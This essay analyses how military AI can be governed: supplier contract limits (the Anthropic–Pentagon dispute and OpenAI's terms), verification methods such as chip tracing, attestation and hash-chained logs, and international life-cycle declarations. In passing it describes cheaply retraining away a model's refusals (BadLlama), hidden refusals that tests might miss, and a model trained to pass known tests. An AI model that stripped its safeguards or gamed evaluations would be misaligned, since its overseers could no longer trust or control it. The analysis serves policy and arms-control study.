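A manufacturer that sells shells can make the buyer promise not to fire them at towns. After delivery, the manufacturer cannot see where the shells land or stop the buyer from firing another. It can refuse to sell more, but a buyer with a full depot may not need any for years.

A company that sells a model by subscription has much more control over how it is used. It can forbid certain uses in its terms and train the model to refuse some requests, or run a second program that blocks them. It can also search its logs for breaches and close a customer's account the same day.

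In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. But Microsoft opened its inquiry only after these reports, and it said it had not looked at the customer's content. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere.

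Even a supplier that reads every request may not recognise a breach. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what happens after the model produces its output. The supplier might see a drone picture go in and coordinates come out, but not whether they go to an officer or to another program. A request to summarise one person's messages also looks the same whether it is the only one that day or one of 100,000, so the supplier has to count requests as well as read them.

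### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the terms. The government version, Claude Gov, had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and customers could use it to conduct offensive cyber operations and analyse foreign intelligence. Anthropic always prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

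Anthropic had little means of enforcing either limit. Once it had supplied the model to the department or a contractor, it could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the program could not block anything. The limits were therefore promises, much like the end-user certificate for a missile. Anthropic's only remaining influence on the model's behavior was the training it had done before delivery.

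In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 made "any lawful use" a required term in the department's AI contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording for three months. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. The department had reason to object, because no commander would want to make that call with a missile on its way. But the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over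 operations beyond its usage terms.

The department became more suspicious after a second incident, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

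Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

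About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both gave the military six months to phase out Claude, so Maven was still using it when the strikes on Iran began the next day. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare did not clearly rule out this use, because the contract, like the Geneva text, left decision-support systems largely unrestricted.

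Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying they were "very close here". The department still ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two courts, two definitions of risk

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. The older one lets the secretary exclude a supplier if "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the statute concerns covert attacks, not open disagreement over contract terms, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

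The second statute, from 2018, is broader. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law required deception and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

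The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the older law, so the two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. They differ more on the risk from updates. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it lacked the access to do this, the government argued that the company might tamper with a later version. The appeals court accepted that concern and said the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Lin replied in effect that the department and its cloud providers test every new version and that the department decides when to install it.

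This disagreement would hardly arise over a missile, because the buyer can keep using the missile it has. A department that wants the latest model within 30 days of release has to trust its supplier again every month. Testing may not remove the need for this trust, because if tests can miss an accidental fault in a learned system, they can also miss a deliberately hidden refusal. But this risk applies to any company's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other black-box models. The risk is therefore a better argument for testing all suppliers than for excluding one.

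The 2018 designation still applies, and MeriTalk explains that it stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request is known.

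### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Until January 2024, OpenAI had banned all military uses. It published extracts from the contract on 28 February and added stronger wording on surveillance a few days later, after public criticism. The table compares those extracts with the terms Anthropic wanted to keep.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
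|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most military uses, apart from the two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies |
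| Technical control | None over Claude Gov once installed | Cloud use only, with OpenAI's own safety filters and cleared staff |

OpenAI's clause on weapons, though it looks similar to Anthropic's, depends on a requirement that may not exist, since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that had passed its reviews could select and attack targets without breaking OpenAI's clause, whereas Anthropic's terms would forbid this. OpenAI says the contract refers to law and policy as they stood at signing, so relaxing the directive later would not weaken the contract. Even so, the clause adds little to what the department already required.

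On surveillance, the amended OpenAI wording is closer to Anthropic's. It is more precise in one respect, because it names commercially bought data. An agency can often buy location records that it would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. The word "intentional" leaves some room for argument about data on Americans collected along with data on foreigners.

OpenAI also kept more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. It runs a filter that could block a request, which a contract clause alone cannot do. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the reported safety layer as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just replaced his company, but the criticism has some basis, because a filter cannot easily detect who will act on a set of coordinates.

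Comparable texts from other suppliers are scarce. Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted all lawful uses for classified work, and Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. In November 2024 Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors from the ban on military use in its Llama licence. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025. Each company relaxed its rules without needing anyone else's consent, so a limit that exists only in a supplier's policy may end whenever the supplier changes that policy.

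### Who should set the limit

The department argues that elected leaders, and officials who answer to them, should decide what the armed forces do within the law. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief for the government, objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Suppliers' limits are also hard to follow in practice if an army uses models from five companies, each with its own terms. Its officers have to know what they may use each model for, and a program that passes work from one model to another may break a rule without anyone noticing.

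Anthropic accepts that the government makes military decisions, and it gave a separate reason for each of its limits. For autonomous warfare, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough and that its makers knew where it failed. This is somewhat convincing, since a supplier has tested the model on far more tasks than a single customer has. But the argument should weaken as the model improves. It would support a ban that lapses once the weapon passes agreed tests in the conditions where the army wants to use it. Either side could check the results.

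Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate. A government could always buy records about a million people, but it needed thousands of analysts to read them all. A model can do that work in days, so an old law that permits the purchase now allows far more surveillance than it did when it was written. That is a good reason to change the law, though an AI company has no special authority to decide how. The department's appeal to democracy is also incomplete, because Congress is elected too and had not told the department to demand these terms.

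A supplier that refuses to sell for a particular use does not prevent that use if the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company. Rozenshtein (2026) argued that the government can stop buying from Anthropic whenever it likes but must use the procurement system that Congress built. This seems the better view of the dispute. The department had good reasons not to depend on a supplier whose terms it rejected, and it could have ended the contract, but its measures went much further. Anthropic estimated that they could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, many times the value of its $200 million agreement, and other companies will know this when they consider enforcing a limit.

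### When the buyer no longer needs the supplier

A contractual limit doesn't fit the three-stage division. It concerns use, but the parties agree on it at acquisition, and the supplier enforces it during deployment. It can also connect the three stages, which separate rules struggle to do, because the same company knows what it sold, delivers each update and may see how the customer uses the system. How much control the supplier keeps depends on where the model runs.

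| How the army gets the model | Can the supplier see its use? | Can the army retrain away refusals? | What the supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription on the supplier's computers | Usually | No, unless the supplier offers retraining | Block requests or end access |
| Installed on a government cloud, like Claude Gov | No | Not without access to the weights | Withhold the next version or sue |
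| Weights delivered to the army | No | Yes | Withhold the next version or sue |
| Open-weight model | No | Yes | Sue, if the licence limits use |

In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters to remove most of its trained refusals. An army that has a model's weights can do the same, and a contract that forbids it will work only if the supplier finds out and a court is willing to intervene.

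An army can also change suppliers. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Maven after thousands of employees protested, and other companies took over the work. Google's refusal kept its own staff out of the project and perhaps delayed it, but did not limit what the Pentagon could do. If every leading supplier insisted on the same term, the Pentagon could still use an open-weight model a few months behind the best closed ones. The licence for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, does not exclude military use. Many of the best open models are Chinese, which would make the American military hesitate to use them but might not deter a smaller army.

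The limits suppliers write into contracts are also national. An agreement between an American company and the American government is not international regulation in Held's sense, and other countries have no right to complain if it is breached. Anthropic's surveillance clause protected Americans but not foreigners, who could be watched with the same model. China's army has its own suppliers, which the Pentagon's contracts do not bind.

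Governments could make such limits international by writing them into export licences. An American licence to sell model access to an ally's defence ministry might forbid autonomous attacks on people and require the supplier to end the service after a proven breach. The ally would then be bound by a promise to another government as well as to a company. Breaches would still be hard to prove, and the arrangement would fail once the ally had its own copy of the weights.

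## Verification: what one state can check about another at each stage

Suppose the United States licenses a targeting model to an ally on condition that no drone uses it to attack people without an operator's approval. American officials would have to find out what another country's software does, as they would under a treaty with a rival. Examining the drones might tell them, but the examiners would also learn how to defeat the drones.

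### Why governments turn inspectors away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats a dilemma over inspections as the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must learn enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that their own government could use the knowledge in an attack. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors looking for banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had nothing to hide, but expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed weaknesses in its forces, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement of those years limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

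In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret while another watches from outside. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, the first state will keep a promise not to arm if

(*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that the other state notices one that has not yet succeeded, and *k* is the programme's cost. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under the punishment for cheating, and *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The left side is what the cheat risks losing, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

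If *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 0.1, the right side is 4, and the promise holds only if *τ* is at least one in three. If satellites and spies would detect only one programme in ten, the states need inspectors. But the inspectors may learn so much that their government would gain more by breaking the deal than by keeping it. If that happens before *τ* reaches one in three, no deal is possible.

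Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns immediately when a programme succeeds. That is reasonable for a fleet of bombers, but an army could finish a better targeting model without anyone outside noticing. If success is no easier to notice than the attempt, the required chance in this example rises from 33 to 40 per cent.

### Where AI falls

This problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply armed forces and the economy have integrated it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, but if the technology is widely integrated, a close look at one use exposes many others.

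"Dual Use Deception" (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses 24 military technologies to test whether arms control depends on how easily states can tell military from civilian uses and how much inspections would reveal about a country's other forces. In 1964 the United States wanted inspections to verify a freeze on long-range missiles, because Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were kept in silos, unlike the space rockets, so the two governments could limit missiles without inspectors. Military and civilian spacecraft became harder to tell apart over the same period, since one that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Military and civilian nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart, but inspecting them reveals little about the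 rest of a country's forces, so many governments let inspectors in.

Technologies that do badly on both counts fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where they found almost no agreements. They place drones since 2006 in this zone and expect AI to fall there too. That forecast goes beyond their data, which cover complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them but not components. It is still understandable, because a toll company's lorry detector and an army's tank detector may run the same code, and an army may use one language model for both payroll and target lists.

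The forecast fits some kinds of AI better than others. Nobody can tell from outside what a large training run is for, but it takes thousands of chips. The buildings that house them are hard to hide and need not contain any military secrets. A tank detector on a drone is easy to hide, and inspecting it could reveal military secrets. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe advise governments to regulate what states do instead of what they own, and to accept that they can respond only after the damage is done.

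### Acquisition: finding the chips and checking what they did

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate the size of the smallest computing site that others can find. They start from data by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave roughly a million untraced. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the total.

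A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look unusual on a building of 2,000 square metres. In a test, one program that searched satellite pictures recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller found on hotels and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records are of limited help, because paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw constant power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide even a site with 100,000 chips.

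If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A container with 100 chips would need 79 years for the same run, but it could repeat the training of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama model, which took 8 × 10²² operations, in 23 days.

If a state declares a site, inspectors can check the state's account of what the chips there did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes a method that repeats parts of the training. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, along with the data for each interval. Inspectors pick some intervals at random and rerun them on a computer they trust. Small differences from the saved weights are normal, because chips do not always round numbers in the same way, but a large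 one means the declaration is false. If a developer has faked 100 of 1,000 intervals, rerunning 30 of them has a 96 per cent chance of catching it and takes 3 per cent of the original computing.

This shows that the declared training happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors can look for undeclared work by comparing the power the chips used with the power the declared training should have needed. If they can account for 95 per cent of the work in a hall of 10,000 chips, the remaining 5 per cent is the work of 500 chips. In a hundred days, those 500 chips could do more than twenty times the computing behind that Llama model.

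Baker and colleagues accept this limit. Their scheme covers only work that takes thousands of chips several months, and they note that much smaller models may be enough for narrow military purposes.

### Deployment: which version is running

Inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the very similar SS-25, which the treaty allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, for which inspectors have no comparable physical test. Two drones with different model weights look and weigh the same.

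A digital check could partly fill the gap. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. For the tank detector on a drone, the check might work like this:

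1. The ministry puts the approved weights, program and settings into one file, adds a long secret random number, and gives the other state the file's fingerprint.
2. The drone's computer contains a secret key that its manufacturer put there and that nobody is supposed to be able to read. When the computer starts, it checks each layer of system software before running it, which engineers call secure boot.
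3. An inspector sends the drone a new random number.
4. The computer calculates the fingerprint of the file it is running, joins it to the inspector's number and signs both with the secret key.
5. The inspector checks the signature with a matching public key and compares the fingerprint with the one from the ministry.

Engineers call this procedure attestation. The inspector's number stops the army from replaying yesterday's answer. The ministry's secret number protects the contents of the file from guessing. A reporting threshold with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, so if the file contained no secret number, anyone who had the rest of it could find the threshold by trying them all.

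The fingerprints will differ whether someone has replaced the pilot's tap with automatic target selection or corrected a spelling mistake in a menu. They do not show how much the file has changed or whether the change matters, so the two states still have to agree on which updates need a new approval.

A perfect match shows that the drone runs the version the ministry named, but not how that version behaves. The inspector's government may never have tested it, and it could mistake ambulances for tanks. The check also covers only the computer that responded, and a second one hidden behind the camera could take over after launch.

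*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for one state to test another's model without being given a copy. The two states would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The owner would bring the model there, and a program would confirm that its fingerprint matched the earlier one and then run the other state's tests. Only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the building.

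Even yes-or-no test results can reveal a lot about a model. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 camouflage patterns fools a state's tank detector. Another state could test whether the detector recognises tanks in all of the first 500 patterns, then keep halving the group that contains the exception. Ten results would identify the pattern. The owner would therefore want to see the tests in advance, but could then train the detector to pass them.

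Attestation is already on sale. Nvidia and other chip designers have built or announced versions of it as part of confidential computing, which lets several parties run a program on data that none of them can see in full. Britain's AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot to test models confidentially. These products mainly protect customers from hackers and cloud companies, but a treaty partner would need protection from a government that owns the chip, can take it apart in a laboratory and may control the factory that made it. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in security features of this kind made by Intel and AMD.

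### Use: records that nobody can quietly rewrite

Fingerprints can also protect the records of an attack. Each time the targeting software recommends a target or an officer approves one, the system writes an entry. It then calculates

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

where *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint from the entry before. Every fingerprint therefore depends on all earlier entries. Once a day the army deposits the latest one with a neutral body. It takes up 32 bytes and reveals neither the targets nor how many there were.

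Suppose an ambulance was mistaken for a tank, and someone raises its logged score to hide that an operator had lowered the threshold. Every fingerprint after that entry changes, so the last one no longer matches the one deposited. An investigator would notice this without seeing any of the army's other records.

The method does not stop an army from writing a false entry in the first place, leaving out an attack or refusing to open the log. An agreement can deal with refusal by making it a breach in itself, an option Baker and colleagues mention. Omissions are harder to catch because the army controls the machine that writes the entries.

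*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check targeting software that runs in a data centre. The other state would fingerprint and time-stamp everything that passes over the link between the data centre and the outside world. If questions arose later, the operator would have to show that the declared work matched that traffic. An army that said its software had only summarised reports would have trouble explaining why the traffic included a thousand sets of coordinates. If officers' approvals came back over the same link, the record would also show whether each took 20 seconds or half an hour, but not whether the officer spent that time studying the target.

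A promise of "human control" is loosely worded, and only people can report whether a state keeps it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that whistleblowers and interviews can test such promises, while technical checks often establish only narrow facts about a model. The Israeli officers who described approving targets in 20 seconds gave outsiders information that no model fingerprint could have provided, and they did so without any official programme to protect them.

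Whether someone reports a violation depends partly on how many people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model. If each person in a group that size had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would. For a team of 20, which is more than enough to adapt a tank detector, the chance would be 18 per cent. Soldiers who might face a treason charge probably have less than a 1 per cent chance each of reporting.

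### How close the proposals are to working

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers of verification:

- security features inside the AI chips;
- devices that record data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

The layers are largely independent, so a state that defeats one still has to get past the others. Only the last three could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them.

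Changing the chips would be slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues give an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, or $120 billion to replace 4 million. At that price, replacing all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $600 billion, although owners replace old chips every few years anyway. Research budgets have been tiny by comparison. The working paper mentions $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of such designs, and another $2 million to $10 million that funders announced in 2025 for hardware of this general kind.

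Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about devices outside the chips, which they think engineers could design, build and install in perhaps several months. New features inside chips would take several years to spread. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. These estimates are not fully independent of the RAND paper, since Miles Brundage is an author of both. The estimate of several months covers only the devices, and Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of working out from recorded traffic what a group of chips was really doing.

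| Check | Mainly for | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Acquisition | In use, without the other state's consent | A way to find small or well-hidden sites |
| Visits to data centres | Acquisition | Methods that inspectors could use now | An AI treaty that requires them; enough inspectors |
| Meters and traffic recorders | Acquisition; use in data centres | Ordinary meters and network equipment | Devices that both states trust |
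| Attestation by chips | Deployment | Commercial versions | Security against the chip's owner |
| Neutral data centre for tests | Deployment | A design | A site, and hardware that both states trust |
| Fingerprinted logs | Use | The mathematics and ordinary software | Proof that the log is complete |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | All stages | Practice from other fields | Safety for witnesses under a hostile government |

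*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) supports the entry on visits by rating physical inspection as "currently deployable", but it warns that inspection takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Political interest in verification has grown, mostly for reasons other than weapons. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow the automation of AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American policy group, recommends that the government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying such an agreement. Such a deal would concern a few very large data centres, where these methods work best.

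### Small models and secret software

Rules on AI-enabled weapons are much harder to verify. Harack and colleagues rate their verifiability as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort.

Stricter rules on chips would do little to change this. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have inspectors verify that chips stay switched off if nobody can establish what they are being used for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that its monitoring would begin at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, a size they think outsiders have no good way to find. An army can retrain and run a small tank detector with far less computing power. The draft also allows different checks for sites sensitive for national security, which would probably include those where armies train targeting software.

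Attestation could in principle work on the drone itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states might prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. Sampling would reduce the number of checks, but inspectors would need a larger sample to detect a smaller number of altered drones. If 1 per cent of an army's two million drones, or 20,000, ran different software from the rest, inspectors who tested 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. An agreement might require inspectors to detect far fewer altered drones. If there were only 200, they would have to test about 30,000 drones for the same chance.

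Inspectors would also need a complete list of drones to choose from, and the army could install different software the day after they left. Drones could instead respond to hourly radio checks, but each response would help an enemy locate them.

Secrecy may be an even greater difficulty than numbers. Under New START, the hosts could cover a missile's re-entry vehicles because inspectors only had to count them. Inspectors of targeting software would need to understand the very part its owner wants to hide. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing information to verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons could "create an unacceptable risk". A drone maker in Ukraine has better reason to make that objection, since Russian jammers defeated the Excalibur shell without any information from inspections.

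Governments sometimes change their minds about secrecy. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises Vaynman's later research, which finds that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies. A new government might accept a neutral data centre that its predecessor had refused. It would still have to trust that the other side could not learn from ten test results how to hide its tanks.

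An army that recovers an enemy drone can examine it without anyone's consent, which is how Ukrainian specialists found the Nvidia computer in Russia's V2U drone. If the drone's memory is unencrypted and survived the crash, engineers can copy the model and test it on as many pictures as they like, including some of ambulances. They may learn more than a treaty inspector could, but only after the other side has used the weapon, and only about the version on that drone.

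## Rules for the whole life cycle instead of three stages

Many governments have concluded that one set of rules should apply to a military AI system from its first design until the army retires it, instead of separate rules at three stages. This would cover every version of the system, including software updates made after it is deployed. An army that loses a drone, for example, may already be flying a newer version when engineers take the captured one apart. The duties under this life-cycle approach usually include testing the system, keeping records and making sure that somebody answers for it. The approach is the main rival to stage-by-stage regulation and has had far more diplomatic support.

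### What governments have endorsed

That support is spread over three sets of documents, none of which is legally binding.

| Document | Stages it names | Support | Opposed or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | Development, deployment and use | 47 states by November 2023, including the United States | China and Russia |
| UN General Assembly resolutions (2024 and 2025) | All stages of the life cycle, in the 2024 text | 167 states in 2025 | Russia both times; the United States in 2025 |
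| A Coruña summit document (2026) | Planning, design, development, testing, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning; "use" in a separate paragraph | 45 states by July 2026 | The United States and China |

According to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, the United States launched the declaration in The Hague in February 2023 and revised it that November, by which time 47 states had endorsed it. States should ensure responsible "development, deployment, and use" of military AI, with measures at "relevant stages throughout the life cycle", according to the text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. These three terms resemble Held's, but development is only one way to acquire AI. If an army buys, downloads or steals a model instead of developing it, the declaration applies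 only once the army deploys it. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) describes the declaration as neither a treaty nor a detailed framework.

The UN General Assembly first took up military AI in 2024. Its resolution of 24 December affirmed that international law applies at every stage of the life cycle, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. A March 2024 resolution on civilian AI is more specific and lists eleven stages, from pre-design to decommissioning. It includes sale and procurement, which most of the military documents leave out.

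The United States voted for the 2024 resolution on military AI, but a year later it voted against the successor, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American objection that the successor might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". This fear was exaggerated, since the resolution's main practical result was three days of talks. The United States also opposed a companion resolution asking nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, a year after Biden had affirmed the same principle in Lima.

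The talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected anything binding, and participants largely agreed only that more consultations would be useful. On 30 October the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third resolution, with 171 states in favour. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that it provides for a "structured dialogue".

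The other documents come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. More than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's document, and more than 60 endorsed the second's, in Seoul in 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration on the day (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). By July, Spain's Foreign Ministry listed 45 (*A Coruña Declaration*, 2026). The declaration was the first of the three documents that neither the United States nor China endorsed, and RSIS is unsure whether there will be another summit.

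The A Coruña document, REAIM (2026), is the most practical of the three. It recommends training personnel before they use a system in operations, keeping audit trails and reporting incidents. Its guidance on purchasing is mainly about requiring tests, and it does not address how to stop a transfer to the wrong buyer.

### From combat footage to a new version

The best argument for the life-cycle approach is that the stages of a learned system form a loop. An army can use what it learns from one attack to update every drone it already has, and Ukraine has begun to organise this on a large scale. Missile makers also learn from launches, but they apply most of the lessons to later missiles.

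On 12 March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could use the country's battlefield data to train AI for drones (Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026)). He had first announced the scheme in January, and a cabinet resolution set it up. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* describes millions of images, labelled with what they show, from tens of thousands of combat flights. New flights keep adding to the collection. It includes videos of attacks on soldiers and vehicles, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*.

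One batch of footage could pass through all the stages like this:

1. Ukrainian drones attack armoured vehicles and record the attacks, which is use.
2. Annotators mark the vehicles in 100,000 of the pictures.
3. A foreign company receives access to the pictures and retrains its detector on them.
4. Ukraine obtains the new version, which is acquisition.
5. The army installs it on drones at the front, which is deployment.
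6. The drones attack again and record new pictures.

If an annotator needs 30 seconds for each picture, 20 people working eight hours a day can mark 100,000 in a little over five days. Retraining a small detector may take an afternoon and installing it a night, so the whole circuit could take about a week. Euromaidan Press' *AI data for autonomous drone development* (2026) reports that Fedorov expects partners to get real data and Ukraine to get faster systems. The announcements describe the faster systems as an aim, and there is no clear public example yet of a foreign model that returned to the front after retraining on the shared footage. The pressure to complete the circuit is clear from Fedorov's statement that "We must outperform Russia in every technological cycle," quoted in Steckler and Winter-Levy's *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (2026).

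The way an army uses one version of an AI system also determines what the next version can learn. Suppose the enemy bolts metal sheets onto half of its tanks. A detector still recognises 95 per cent of the ordinary tanks but only 40 per cent of the covered ones. Out of 1,000 tanks, 500 of each kind, it reports 475 ordinary and 200 covered. If the drones save pictures only when the detector reports something, covered tanks make up about 30 per cent of the tanks in the new training data, though they are half of those on the battlefield. Pictures of the 300 covered tanks that the detector missed would be the most useful, but the drones did not save them.

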